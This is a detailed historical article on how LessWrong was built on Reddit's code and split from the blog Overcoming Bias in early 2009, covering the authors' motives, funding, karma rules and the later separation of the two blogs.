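# How LessWrong split off from Overcoming Bias in February 2009

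## Overcoming Bias and the decision to start a new site

In February 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on human reasoning and artificial intelligence, moved from the group blog Overcoming Bias to LessWrong, a new site where readers could publish posts and vote on one another's. A test version was live by 26 February, according to Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*. The new site started with an archive of Yudkowsky's old posts. The economist Robin Hanson, the other main writer on Overcoming Bias, kept the old blog as his own.

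### The blog and the people behind it

Overcoming Bias opened on 20 November 2006 with a post by Hanson called *How To Join*, the first entry in the list of articles on the LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* page. Its theme was how people can bring their beliefs closer to the truth when their minds lean towards overconfidence and wishful thinking. Hanson added a complication that gave the blog much of its character: people also tend to believe that they have already corrected for such biases when they have done nothing of the kind. He proposed to spend a little less effort on each particular topic and a little more on the general problem of being less biased. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice on another blog three days after the launch, reproduced his list of suitable subjects: common patterns of self-deception, statistical tools, aids to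 gathering data, and social institutions that might discourage bias. Other topics could come in so far as they illustrated a bias or its correction. (Transhumanists, the notice's word for several of the founders, favour using technology to extend human abilities.)

Anyone could comment on most posts, but not everyone could write one. Hanson told readers that the forum was "brought to you by" Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), that the editors were selective about who could post, and that would-be authors should send in a link to a thoughtful essay. An early snapshot of the blog, which Rice cites, lists 21 contributors, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed FHI, and the economist Justin Wolfers. The number later grew to "a few dozen", according to Overcoming Bias' *About* page, a retrospective from 2013 or after, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the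 posts. Yudkowsky's *Misc Meta* reported in December 2007 that, after a year of more than two posts a day, only eight people had written ten or more.

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University in Virginia. He came to economics late, after master's degrees in physics and philosophy and nine years as a research programmer at the aerospace company Lockheed and at NASA, according to the university's *Robin D. Hanson* page. His best-known idea was the prediction market, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. In an autobiographical sketch that the blog Midas Oracle reprinted as *Robin Hanson: My best idea was prediction markets*, he wrote that winning tenure in 2005 had left him free to start blogging. He became a research associate at FHI at about the same time.

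The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a small research centre within Oxford's philosophy faculty. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes its mission as the study of big-picture questions about humanity, including the gravest dangers. FHI closed on 16 April 2024 after nineteen years, so it was only about a year old in November 2006.

Yudkowsky worked for a different organization, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a charity incorporated in July 2000 and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Singularity" meant the prospect that machines smarter than humans would rapidly transform the world. On his personal site, Yudkowsky traces his work to the statistician I. J. Good, who coined the term "intelligence explosion" for what might follow once an AI could keep raising its own intelligence by rewriting itself. Yudkowsky's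 aim was what he called Friendly AI, a machine of this sort whose goals would remain good for people. The institute needed researchers who could follow that argument and donors to fund them, and Yudkowsky raised both needs when he wrote about LessWrong.

### Size and fatigue

The blog did well by its own figures. On its first anniversary, Hanson reported half a million distinct reader visits and over twelve thousand comments. Technorati, a service that ranked blogs, placed it 7,946th among all blogs. Cowen (2007) recommended it in *Expert Sitings* to readers of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, though he was Hanson's colleague at George Mason. In March 2008, Yudkowsky announced a million cumulative daily visits and a place in Technorati's top 5,000, up from 7,946th. By November 2008, he reported more than a quarter of a million pageviews a month. Visits and pageviews measure different things,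 so these numbers can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

In the anniversary post, *Overcoming Bias After One Year*, Hanson wrote that he had been wondering for some time whether he should be blogging at all. He said the blog was "less of a conversation than I'd hoped", even among the co-authors. Putting an idea out quickly felt good, but blogging took time, and he was not sure that others would ever build on his ideas. He decided to "split the difference" by cutting back from six posts a week to three, and added that Yudkowsky would probably go on posting daily for a while.

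A year later Hanson was closer to stopping. In *Last Post Requests?*, he told readers that he was "strongly tempted" to quit for a while to free up time for more ambitious projects, and he asked which topics they would like him to cover first. He mentioned that his two-year anniversary was coming up "in a few weeks", and the blog had started on 20 November 2006, so he must have written the post in late October or early November 2008, shortly before Yudkowsky proposed a new site. Hanson did not propose a new site in either post.

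Yudkowsky had a different problem, which was that his enormous writing project kept growing. In November 2007 alone he wrote 40,965 words of posts, excluding comments, and remarked that he had been wondering why he felt tired. The posts were raw material for a book, or "blook", and he laid out a timetable in *Penguicon & Blook* in March 2008. He would finish the long serial arguments on rationality, which he expected to take at least two more months, then perhaps spend a month or two on transhumanist topics, with a self-imposed deadline of August 2008. After that he would switch to shorter, self-contained posts, maybe four a week, and use the free days to compile the old ones into electronic books. He planned to follow these with a large printed compendium and a short popular book.

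August passed, and in mid-November Yudkowsky told readers that he was not finished but was "way over schedule" and had to move on soon. He would stop posting daily, though he would not stop entirely and doubted that he could. He added that Hanson would also cut back after the two of them held a long-planned debate on AI. The blog relied on one or two posts a day, and was about to lose most of them.

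### *Whither OB?*

On 17 November 2008, Yudkowsky raised the problem with readers in a post called *Whither OB?* and set out three directions the blog could take.

Overcoming Bias could recruit more writers. Seven people each writing one post a week would keep the blog at a post a day, and regular readers would notice little change. Yudkowsky's one condition was that quality not drop. He did not say where the seven would come from, and the blog's history suggested they would be hard to find. Only eight people had written ten or more posts by the end of 2007, and two of them were the men who now wanted to write less. The remaining six were one short of the number needed, even if all of them had been willing to write every week.

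The next possibility was to let readers write posts. The argument for it rested on a single post, discussed below. The argument against it was that if readers sent in hundreds of submissions, neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson would have time to vet them. Yudkowsky's answer was to hand most of the vetting to the readers as well. Anyone could post to a community forum and readers would vote on the posts, but the editors would still decide which ones to promote to a front page.

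Another option was to close the blog to new submissions, keep the archive online permanently and say that it had had a good run. Yudkowsky cited "Nick", presumably Bostrom, as saying that they should not keep going if that meant a slow degeneration. Of the three options, this was the most defensible on quality, since an archive cannot get worse. Yudkowsky resisted it because the blog had a quarter of a million pageviews a month. He thought they had "built something that seems like it should be important", and stopping then felt premature to him.

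He favoured a mixture. Overcoming Bias would stay open, with fewer posts "of the same gravitas" and an open invitation to new authors, while a separate community site would carry readers' submissions and shorter, more frequent pieces. He had plenty of light material of his own for the new site. In most of the rest of the post, he asked for advice on software and said that FHI and SIAI had both offered money if it was needed.

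Under this plan, Yudkowsky and Hanson would both stay at Overcoming Bias, and the community site would take the lighter traffic. The plan did not include either author leaving with his archive. Someone registered lesswrong.com on 10 December, a little over three weeks later.

### The professor who lied once a lecture

The case for opening up the site rested on *My Favorite Liar*, a post by a reader named Kai Chang. Chang described an economics professor, "Dr. K", who taught a dry course on corporate finance and announced in the first class that every lecture would contain one lie for the students to catch. They caught the early lies immediately, but most of them missed the later ones. When nobody had found the lie, the students stayed silently in their seats after the lecture, then worked out theories in study groups before the next class. After the most difficult lecture of the term, they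 spent a weekend developing theories, all of which Dr. K rejected. That lecture contained no false statement, so the lie was his claim on the first day that every lecture would have one.

The story suited the blog because it was about a habit of checking what one hears, needed no theory, and came from an ordinary person's experience. Yudkowsky reported that it was the most popular post Overcoming Bias had run and was still drawing visitors. Neither he nor Hanson nor any of the regular editors had written it. Yudkowsky suggested that if one reader in ten had a single story as good as this, there was a lot of material that the blog's way of working could not reach.

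This is weak evidence. Chang's success showed that a reader could write an excellent post, but not how many others could, and the most popular post in a two-year archive is by definition untypical. The post was also published under the existing system, in which editors chose what to run, so it supported inviting more guest authors at least as much as it supported a site where anybody could publish. It did show that the blog's appeal did not depend wholly on its two main writers, which was the point most in need of support because both were about to cut back.

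### Why a community

In *Whither OB?*, Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to try to launch "an online rationalist community", by which he meant people who work at improving their own reasoning. He did not present the site as a means of advancing his work on AI.

He had openly made such a connection before, but about the book. In the comments under *Penguicon & Blook*, a reader asked what the book could achieve, given that people involved with SIAI had already read the posts. Yudkowsky answered in March 2008 that the "obvious ulterior motive" was recruitment. He hoped that, seven years after publication, he could hire researchers who had read the popular book as graduate students and then practised for years, with money from hedge-fund traders who had read it as undergraduates. Most of the people then joining SIAI, he wrote, had come through things he had written ten years earlier and now considered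 garbage. He wanted to start attracting future recruits early because the results would take so long to appear.

He applied the same reasoning to the site in *...And Say No More Of It*, written in February 2009, days before the site opened. He had tried for years to build a movement directly around the Singularity, but it "just wasn't getting traction". One of his many motives for Overcoming Bias and LessWrong was therefore to produce rationalists first and then try to recruit some of them, with the emphasis on "some". He argued that anyone who teaches rationality to win supporters must still teach it for its own sake and accept that many students will go elsewhere, because otherwise the teaching will be bad and the recruiting will fail too.

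Yudkowsky feared that talk of Friendly AI would spoil the new site, and explained why with the old example of a lawyer who spends an hour serving in a soup kitchen. The lawyer would do more good by working that hour at the firm and donating the pay, which could hire five people for the kitchen. But volunteering in person keeps the lawyer attached to the cause and makes a real donation more likely later. Outsiders have many ways to volunteer for the cause of human rationality, such as letters to editors, campus events and flyers, but almost none for AI research, because they cannot do it. Logically, someone who believes that flyers help both rationality and Friendly AI should hand them out with more enthusiasm than someone who believes only in the first benefit. Yudkowsky had observed the reverse, because people lost the will to do preliminary tasks that looked dull compared with building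 the AI. At his request, LessWrong would therefore begin with a two-month ban on the subject. He also apologised to readers who had no interest in the Singularity for having written so much about it in the preceding months.

One commenter objected that this could not work even in principle, because nobody can maximise two things at once, so any step toward the hidden goal must take something away from the open one. Yudkowsky hinted at an answer more than he argued for it. He pointed out that people are not perfect reasoners, so aiming straight at a goal can be a poor way to reach it. This is a fair answer, and the failure of his direct appeals was some evidence for it, but it does not explain how a reader could tell when the hidden goal had begun to distort the open one.

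After the launch he stated the connection publicly and more broadly. In the 2009 essay *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, he called it a "not-so-hidden agenda" of the site that many causes gain when people reason better, and gave atheism and the legalisation of marijuana as examples. He presented SIAI as merely an extreme case, where years of getting bogged down had driven him back a step, to "creating rationalists". (The later book version of the essay uses the institute's new name.) In April 2009, in *Go Forth and Create the Art!*, he gave a more personal reason for wanting readers' votes. Every community he had tried to build had decayed as soon as he withdrew a little of his attention, and he hoped that karma, the running score that users earn from one another's votes, would prevent this. He had just announced that he meant to write less, so a site that could keep its standards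 without him had an obvious appeal.

Later accounts are tidier. In February 2010, on an *Open Thread* begun by CronoDAS, a commenter complained that a good thinker's online followers pick up little of that thinker's quality, and Yudkowsky replied that this was "more or less exactly the problem" LessWrong was designed to solve. He had not put it that way in November 2008. According to LessWrong's current history page, written in 2016 or later, Yudkowsky failed to teach his mailing list to use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given evidence, withdrew to do AI research, made too little progress alone, and turned to teaching the skills that future researchers would need. The page dates the mailing list to around 2001, but Rice dates its first message to 6 February 2000. The part about recruiting agrees with what Yudkowsky wrote in March 2008 and February 2009. The page omits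 the overdue writing schedule and the two authors' wish to cut back, which prompted *Whither OB?*.

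## The software, the voting rules and the backers

In *Whither OB?* Yudkowsky asked readers what software could support the community he had in mind. He wanted readers to be able to vote posts, links and comments up and down, as on Reddit. Comments needed better threading, with each reply under the comment it answered. Busy readers needed a way to see only the new comments on posts they had flagged. He also wanted readers to be able to find and meet others who lived nearby. He did not want anything designed for people with time to waste, which he thought ruled out much of the web software then in fashion.

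He already knew of Scoop, the program behind the discussion site Kuro5hin and the political blog Daily Kos. Readers suggested Slash, Vanilla and the system behind the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, though nobody knew whether its owners would release it. Some wanted no voting at all. One cited MetaFilter, where a handful of human moderators kept order, and another preferred the forum Something Awful, which charged members to join and kept the money if it banned them. Another commenter said that Reddit's source code was now open and that no site had a better commenting system. By late January 2009 Yudkowsky had settled on Reddit's code, which already provided voting and threading, two of the four things on his list.

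### Reddit's code and what it lacked

Reddit had published the code only five months before he asked. Willison (2008) recorded the release on 18 June 2008 in *Reddit release their codebase*. Reddit belonged to the magazine publisher Condé Nast and was much smaller than its rival Digg. According to Linux Journal's *Get Ready to Reddit the Code*, Reddit hoped to gain ground by letting users write the features they wanted instead of waiting for its staff to do it.

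The code was free, but its licence set two conditions, which Hedengren's *Reddit Goes Open Source* repeats from Reddit's announcement. Anyone who ran the code on a public site had to publish any changes to it and make clear that the site ran on Reddit's code. LessWrong's developers therefore had to publish their version, whether or not they wanted outside help.

Reddit's programmers had written the site in the language Python, using Pylons, a toolkit for building websites. They had also built some parts themselves, which outsiders could not look up in a manual. zzzeek (2008), in *Reddit.com Goes Open Source*, found a custom database layer that seemed to have its own system for caching, or keeping frequently used data close at hand. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Wanted*, warned potential helpers that the code had little documentation and no unit tests, the small programs that check whether each part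 still works after a change.

The biggest difference was that people used Reddit to share links, while a blog needs essays, so the new site had to accept full posts. Yudkowsky promised an editor that would show the formatting as the writer typed, and an end to Overcoming Bias's limit of fifty comments per page. Better tools for reading his long series of posts in order would come only after the site was running.

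Readers could comment on Overcoming Bias without an account, but not on LessWrong, because Reddit's code had no provision for it. Yudkowsky thought that anonymous commenting probably mattered for attracting newcomers and hoped to restore it later. Until then people would have to register, but they would solve a captcha (a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs) only once instead of with every comment. A reader proposed a shared account called "anonymous" with a public password. Another replied that Reddit users had tried this for a thread of confessions, and that within hours a vandal had logged in and deleted some of the best ones.

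In late January Yudkowsky estimated that the remaining work would "theoretically" take one to two weeks. The test version appeared about a month later, on 26 February. According to the notice quoted in the *Timeline of the rationality community*, only administrators could post, and everyone else was there to test registration, commenting and threading. The other two items on the November list were not ready. In the thread for bugs and requests, readers were still asking for a way to pick out new comments, and one suggested a map based on the locations in users' profiles.

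### Trike Apps

The site was programmed by Trike Apps, a software company then trading as Tricycle Developments, and in particular by a new employee, Wesley Moore. In *My First New Site is Live*, Moore (2009) wrote that he had been turning Reddit's code into "a kind of community blogging platform" since joining the company in January. It was his first Python project and, apart from personal sites, the first website he had worked on from start to finish. He reported that the site had gone live "on Thursday", which fits 26 February, so he had worked on it for at most eight weeks before launch.

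During Moore's first days with real users, someone with what he called a questionable name posted off-topic material. Readers also posted so many problems and requests in the bug thread that he expected plenty of work.

The company put the code on GitHub, a service where programmers store and share their work, and tracked bugs on a similar service run by Google. It also ran the site, which the About page describes as "hosted and maintained by Trike Apps". According to one bug report, the site's search box sent people to a test copy at the company's Australian web address.

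On 11 March 2009 Yudkowsky asked for volunteers who knew Python and would donate "a noticeable amount of time to a good cause". The list of outstanding jobs used two labels. "Contributions-Welcome" marked small tasks, such as making the registration page explain which usernames were valid. "Contributions-LeaveItToUs" marked large tasks and tasks where Tricycle, the main developers, had firm views about the design. Experienced volunteers could still attempt these, but the developers might have to spend time discussing the work with them.

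Three years later, outsiders still found it hard to start working on the code. Schwaber wrote in *Hacking on LW* (2012) that he had set up a working copy in the site's early days but let it lapse, partly because he did not know the Pylons framework. When he tried again, he could not find where the developers talked to one another or which version of the database he needed. Matthew Fallshaw of Trike passed his questions on to Moore and to David Powell, the colleague who had recently done most of the work. In 2017, after the code had been in use for eight years, the team building a replacement gave its age, complexity and "monolithic design" as reasons to start over, according to LessWrong's notes for developers. They also called it one of the few successful extensions of Reddit's code.

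### Who paid for it

Moore did the work as part of his job, not as a volunteer. The surviving accounts do not show whether anyone paid his employer for it. Moore mentions neither a client nor a fee. Yudkowsky made clear in his appeal that outside helpers would be unpaid, but he did not give Tricycle's terms.

Evidence from later years weakly suggests that Trike donated its work or charged a reduced price. Maxwell (2013), in *System Administrator Appreciation Day*, thanked Trike for "creating & maintaining Less Wrong", and commenters added their thanks, one praising the company's time and effort. Fallshaw also served on SIAI's board. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a digest of the charity's tax filings under its later name, lists him as an unpaid director in each year from 2014 to 2017. But people also thank suppliers they pay, and a board seat five years after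 the launch is poor evidence of what the company charged in 2009.

FHI and SIAI had offered money "if necessary", so Yudkowsky was not limited to free software. He chose it anyway, which removed one reason to use the money, though somebody still had to adapt the code and run the servers.

In *About Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky (2009) gave FHI the public credit, writing that the site was "brought to you by" the institute but that neither FHI nor Oxford University necessarily endorsed the views on it. Hanson had used the same phrase for Overcoming Bias in 2006. The phrase establishes some kind of sponsorship but not the amount, and FHI could have contributed its name, money or both.

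SIAI's contribution is easier to trace, because it paid Yudkowsky's salary while he wrote for the site and organised it. A reader reviewed the charity's tax filings for 2002 to 2009 in *SIAI* (2011). The review calls SIAI the founder of LessWrong and lists the site among the charity's 2009 milestones, but identifies no payment for software or hosting.

An earlier draft, *SIAI Fundraising*, seemed to have found money for LessWrong, but the money was pay for a writer, not for programmers. The 2009 filing listed $83,934 beside a description of Yudkowsky finishing his series of posts on the site, and the reader took it for a bonus on top of his salary. Yudkowsky replied that he had received only his standard salary, and that about $84,000 sounded right for the total. The reader agreed that he had counted the same money twice. Elsewhere the form gave Yudkowsky's pay as $95,550, which he attributed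 to the payroll company paying his first month of 2010 in the wrong tax year. One month out of thirteen would explain only $7,350 of the $11,616 difference between the two figures.

The review does not prove that SIAI paid nothing towards the software. It sorts spending into broad groups such as contracts, travel and programmes, and one of these could include a modest bill from a software company without listing it separately. Its author urged the charity to itemise its programme costs in more detail. The original forms for 2008 and 2009, which ProPublica offers for download without extracted figures, might show such a payment. In about 2017, LessWrong Wiki's *Administration* listed Trike as the host and SIAI's successor as the source of financial support, but that describes the site's last years on the old code.

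### Karma in March 2009

For the first week, readers could only comment and vote. In *Posting now enabled*, Yudkowsky (2009) opened publishing on 5 March to readers with at least 20 karma points. An administrator could temporarily waive the requirement. He named himself and Hanson as administrators, asked people to come to him first, and said waivers should be rare in the long run.

Each upvote on a post or comment added a point to the author's karma, and each downvote took one away. Replies earned no karma. One user suggested that they should, arguing that a reply is a greater compliment than a vote, but another answered that trolls also get plenty of replies.

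The software also automatically voted for each new comment on its author's behalf, and this vote counted towards the author's karma. Yudkowsky confirmed that this was unintended and would be fixed, but said it was not urgent. Until then, a user could reach the 20 points needed to publish by writing twenty comments that nobody else voted on. A user called swestrup, who had 19 points, drew attention to this by posting a comment that he expected to take him to 20, and asked whether people would punish him for trying it. Some did, and the comment fell from +1 to −2 within seconds, though it soon recovered. He then voted against it himself to see whether the site allowed that. The score dropped by two, from +1 to −1, because his new vote replaced the automatic one.

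Twenty points was thus a low bar, and Yudkowsky did not rely on it to keep standards up. He expected to be somewhat less strict than Overcoming Bias, which had screened posts in advance, because readers could vote a bad post down and editors could decline to promote it to the front page. He suggested that readers should demand more enlightenment from a post the further it strayed from rationality. According to the progress report *Less Wrong*, the site had published 113 articles by 24 April, 100 of them since 5 March. That total includes posts by the administrators, who never needed the points.

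### The later rules

The About page is an unreliable guide to these first rules. It is dated 23 February 2009, three days before the test version appeared, but its text mentions a wiki that did not exist until 12 March and a discussion area that came even later. A note at the top refers to changes made in 2018. The voting rules on the page date from some time in between.

| | March 2009 | About page, as later edited |
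|---|---|---|
| Vote on a post | 1 point | 10 points on the main site, 1 in the discussion area |
| Vote on a comment | 1 point | 1 point |
| Karma needed to publish | 20 | 20 on the main site, 2 in the discussion area |
| Limit on votes against others | None announced | Four times the voter's own karma |

The threshold for publishing on the main site stayed at 20 points, but each vote on a post there was now worth ten points. Newcomers still had to earn their first 20 from comments and the discussion area, where a vote was worth one point. An author who published on the main site with exactly 20 points would fall to 10 after a single vote against the post, and could not publish there again until the score recovered. In March 2009 the same vote would have taken away one point.

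The limit on a user's downvotes depended on how many points the user had. A user with 20 points could cast 80 downvotes, and one who had never written anything could cast none.

### A score of 4,294,967,293

In the bug thread, one reader said they had suggested renaming "karma" and received only downvotes. When they returned several days later, the site showed a score of 4,294,967,293, more than 200 million times the karma needed to publish, and they thanked everyone.

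The true score was −3. A computer that stores a whole number in 32 binary digits can represent 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, different values. If the program treats the number as "unsigned", meaning never negative, those values run from 0 to 4,294,967,295. Going below zero then wraps around to the top of the range, as a car's mileage counter wound back past all zeros jumps to all nines. A score of −1 appears as 4,294,967,295, and −3 appears as 2^32 − 3, or 4,294,967,293. The computer stores the same 32 digits for −3 and for 4,294,967,293, and the error lies in how the program reads them. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post of 5 March guessed the cause within two days, after noticing something odd about another user's score.

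A second report does not quite fit this explanation. A user named Annoyance had a reported score of 4,294,967,733 (2^32 + 437), which is too large for an unsigned 32-bit number. The program must have done some arithmetic after the misreading. It may, for instance, have added together two subtotals for each user. A subtotal of −3, misread as 4,294,967,293, plus another of 440 would give the reported score, and Annoyance's real karma would have been 437.

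## How the two blogs were separated

When Yudkowsky announced on 27 January 2009 that the new site would run on Reddit's code, he proposed to stay at Overcoming Bias and have the two sites work as one. Every post would first appear on LessWrong, where readers would vote on it. The chief editors would then promote the posts they approved of to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as LessWrong's front page. Casual readers could keep visiting the old address and see only the promoted posts.

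Under the plan he had sketched ten weeks earlier in *Whither OB?*, Overcoming Bias would have kept its own authors. The new plan tied the sites together more closely, since even Hanson's posts would first appear on LessWrong, alongside everyone else's.

Yudkowsky explained in the comments that the software would have to move a promoted post, not copy it. Google may rank pages lower when the same text appears at two addresses, so a promoted post would disappear from LessWrong and reappear on Overcoming Bias with its comments and tags. Overcoming Bias could hardly have received such a post with its existing setup. Its web address at the time, preserved in Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, belonged to Typepad, a commercial blogging service, and the post's comments would have arrived with threads and votes. Yudkowsky presumably expected Overcoming Bias to switch to the new code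 too.

Hanson was more cautious than Yudkowsky, whose announcement had made the old blog part of the new system. Hanson treated Overcoming Bias as a separate blog that might take in some outside material. He wrote in the same comments that Yudkowsky was developing a new website and would "tentatively" use his position as an editor on both sites to promote some of its posts to Overcoming Bias. How long this continued would depend on whether the posts were good and relevant.

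Yudkowsky also wrote that if readers did not produce good posts, he, Hanson and "Nick" might split Overcoming Bias off again. One reader expected this to happen, arguing that hardly anyone besides the two main authors was submitting posts even then, and that anyone willing to write good posts regularly would rather start their own blog.

### The name

Yudkowsky still called the name "Less Wrong" tentative, although someone had registered lesswrong.com seven weeks earlier. Readers seem to have helped choose it. One commenter recalled voting for LessWrong.com because it was easy to remember alongside OvercomingBias.com, not because of how it sounded. Rice looked for this poll but could not find it, so the other options remain unknown.

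Others disliked the name. One took it to mean that posts on the site were less wrong than average but still wrong, which would discourage people from writing them. Another wanted a name that was easier to find, because a web search for "less wrong" returned 47 million results, against 248,000 for "overcoming bias". A third suggested hosting the site at community.overcomingbias.com, whatever it was called. That address would have suited the January plan but become inconvenient a few months later.

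### Two sites after all

The plan for how the two sites would relate had changed by the time the test version opened. In his Overcoming Bias post *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story… at Less Wrong* (2009), Yudkowsky attributed the revisions to "further discussion among Robin, Nick, and myself" but did not describe them. He wrote that, for the moment, they were waiting to see whether the new site was stable and how threading and voting affected the tone of the comments.

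"Nick" was almost certainly Nick Bostrom. He is the only Nick among the frequent authors named in *Misc Meta*, and he had good reason to join the discussion because his institute had offered money for the new site.

On 5 March, Yudkowsky announced in *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong* that each site would list the other's five most recent posts in its sidebar. He also summarised seven of the first LessWrong posts, but told readers not to expect more such summaries. By 7 March, the idea of making one site the front page of the other had been dropped. A copy of the front page of Overcoming Bias (2009) from that day has the old blog's own posts in the main column and the heading "Less Wrong (sister site)" in the sidebar.

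One reader asked how Yudkowsky and Hanson would decide which site a post belonged on, and another asked why everything couldn't go on LessWrong. In early April, a newcomer who had just learned that LessWrong was only weeks old asked in *Open Thread April 2009* why the blogs had split.

Neither of Yudkowsky's notices gave a reason for dropping the January plan. The one condition he had named for a split, poor contributions from readers, can't have been the cause, because the three men revised the plan before any ordinary reader could publish. Hanson's reluctance to change software is a more likely reason. In June 2009 a LessWrong commenter recalled Hanson saying that he was apprehensive about running his blog on new software. The commenter joked that Hanson must once have had a bad experience with over-ambitious hypertext. Hanson had spent time around Xanadu, a famously ambitious hypertext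 project, during his years in Silicon Valley. The commenter's account is second-hand, but it is consistent with Hanson's guarded comment in January, and the January plan would have required Overcoming Bias to change its software.

Hanson had administrator's powers on LessWrong and published two posts there in its first week, before most readers could post. *Test Your Rationality*, on 1 March, asked how people could check whether they were more rational than others, since nearly everyone finds reasons to think so. *The Costs of Rationality*, two days later, warned that a serious effort to believe the truth can interfere with ordinary life, and asked readers whether they would accept that. Each post drew more than eighty comments.

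### When LessWrong began

The accounts of the launch disagree partly because they count from different events.

| Date | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2008 | Registration of lesswrong.com |
| 27 January 2009 | Announcement of the joint plan |
| 23 February 2009 | Date on the About page |
| 25 February 2009 | Date on the first discussion thread, about how readers became rationalists |
| 26 February 2009 | Announcement of the test version |
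| 5 March 2009 | Publishing opens to readers with enough karma |
| 28 May 2009 | Latest possible date for the forwarding of Yudkowsky's old posts |

The best date for the opening is 26 February, when Yudkowsky invited the readers of Overcoming Bias to register and comment. His invitation is timestamped 4:06 on 27 February in Universal Time, which was still the evening of the 26th in California. The two earlier February dates were for preparations. One could also argue for 5 March, on the grounds that a community blog begins when the community can write for it. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, dates the founding to "early March 2009", which would fit this view.

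Wikipedia's date of 1 February matches none of these events. LessWrong was still unfinished then, and that day Yudkowsky published *The Super Happy People*, the third instalment of his science-fiction serial, on Overcoming Bias. Perhaps an editor knew only that LessWrong had opened in February 2009 and filled in the first day of the month.

On his personal site, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he had blogged daily at Overcoming Bias "from August 2007 through May 2009". He must have written or revised this well after the year in the page's copyright notice, since the page also uses the Singularity Institute's later name. The end date is about three months too late. His new essays appeared on LessWrong from 27 February onwards, and the front page of Overcoming Bias for the first six days of March has only one post by him, announcing that publishing had opened on LessWrong. He may have been counting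 all his daily writing, wherever he published it, or thinking of the month in which his old posts changed address.

### Moving the archive

LessWrong opened without those old posts. Yudkowsky wrote in his notice of 26 February that none had been imported yet. However, LessWrong's *About Less Wrong [old]*, a later description of the site, dates their use as "seed material" to February 2009, as does Rice's timeline. The mistake is easy to make because the imported posts kept their original dates. LessWrong's archive now continues back through the months before the site existed, and nothing marks where the Overcoming Bias posts end and LessWrong's own begin.

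The evidence for the real date comes from LessWrong Wiki's *Talk:Overcoming Bias/Yudkowsky's Posts* (2009), where volunteers discussed a list of Yudkowsky's posts on the old blog. On 18 May Vladimir Nesov answered a question about using the list and mentioned no change in the links. On 28 May he noted that they "now redirect to Less Wrong", and proposed listing the posts by author instead of under Overcoming Bias. The forwarding therefore probably began between those dates. The posts could have been copied earlier, at any time after the test version opened.

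Forwarding took anyone who clicked on an old overcomingbias.com link to one of Yudkowsky's posts to the same post on LessWrong, so years of links between his essays and from other people's sites kept working. It also dealt with the duplicate problem he had raised in January, because search engines would find only one copy. But forwarding had to be set up at the old address, so it needed the help, or at least the consent, of whoever controlled Overcoming Bias. Hanson gave up a large part of his blog's archive and the visitors who came with it.

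### Overcoming Bias becomes Hanson's blog

Hanson turned Overcoming Bias into a personal blog some time after LessWrong opened. On 6 March somebody else was still writing there, in a post that began with what "Robin is always keen to remind us". On 13 April the statistician Gelman (2009) listed it among five blogs he thought he could keep up with, and said it was fun, if frustrating, to try to communicate with people he probably disagreed with on 95% of issues. By June the blog's About page described the change as complete, so Hanson must have made it between mid-April and some point in June, around the time Yudkowsky's posts left the blog.

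In the version of the page that a LessWrong reader quoted that month, Hanson called Yudkowsky his "fantastic co-blogger" and wrote that the topics had gradually drifted. Yudkowsky had decided early in 2009 to move to a new sister blog, and this seemed to Hanson a good moment to make Overcoming Bias his own. Hanson added that his colleague Tyler Cowen had warned him from the start that its lead authors' personalities define a blog better than its topic does, and that he had learned Cowen was right. The current Overcoming Bias page keeps the outline of this story but leaves out Cowen.

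The blog's history supports Cowen's view fairly well. One reader responding to *Whither OB?* called the blog the "Robin and Eliezer show" with occasional guest hosts, and another read it for Yudkowsky and, to a lesser extent, for Hanson. After Yudkowsky left, Hanson was its only main author.

Chris Masse, who ran the prediction-market blog Midas Oracle, thought the principle was wrong and offered Freakonomics as a counterexample. Freakonomics was a group blog on economics hosted by *The New York Times*, with active co-authors and regular guest posts. It shows that a group blog can last, but it is an awkward example for Masse's purpose because it took its name from a best-selling book and many readers came for the book's two authors.

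The other contributors to Overcoming Bias did not all move to LessWrong. Justin Wolfers was by then writing for Freakonomics, and his four posts from 2007 stayed on Overcoming Bias. David Balan, one of the eight most frequent authors in 2007, was posting on LessWrong by 21 July 2009, according to the archive at GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the site. The LessWrong Wiki mentions "other contributors" who moved with Yudkowsky, which is true of Balan but gives little information about the rest. Overcoming Bias had become Hanson's personal blog, but he took on three co-bloggers in 2012 to free up time for a book, then went back to writing alone in 2013.

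### Expelled or departed

Masse also gave the most hostile account of the split. He wrote of an "Overcoming Bias purge" that Wolfers had somehow escaped, and in another post described the LessWrong group as people whom Hanson had "expelled from his blog". Hanson answered that Yudkowsky had left by choice to build a community with "fancy comment karma software", and had not been purged or expelled. He said Yudkowsky had asked to take his old posts with him, which nobody else had done. He added that the people who wrote the software for Yudkowsky's site had also written the code for Hanson's new one.

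Masse's evidence was that old links to Yudkowsky's posts now led to LessWrong, while Wolfers's posts were still in place. Hanson's answer explains both facts, since Yudkowsky had asked for the change and Wolfers had not. A purge would explain only the first, and poorly, because an editor who throws an author out has no reason to send him readers. Masse often mocked Hanson (he called him "Our Master Of All Universes"), so he may not have meant "purge" very seriously. Hanson was an interested party, but Yudkowsky also wrote that he had moved the posts himself, and LessWrong's About page still presents the site as a sister to Overcoming Bias.

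In June 2009, some of LessWrong's own readers voiced a milder suspicion. One thought that the new technology looked like an excuse for part of the community to break away. Another answered that the simplest explanation was a disagreement about direction, since LessWrong was easy to join and centred on its community, while Overcoming Bias was now explicitly Hanson's. This reader had noticed that when a professional disagreement ends a collaboration without much ill feeling, people often praise their former colleague as warmly as Hanson had praised Yudkowsky. The first reader objected that two sites meant extra work and a divided readership, which made sense only if the two goals really conflicted, and asked why both could not be pursued on an Overcoming Bias that ran on LessWrong's software.

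That was more or less the plan in January 2009, so the question was a good one. A disagreement over direction would explain why the plan failed, and Hanson's comment at the time suggests that he had never fully adopted it. The argument from his compliments is much weaker, since people also praise former colleagues because they like them.

### The debate about AI

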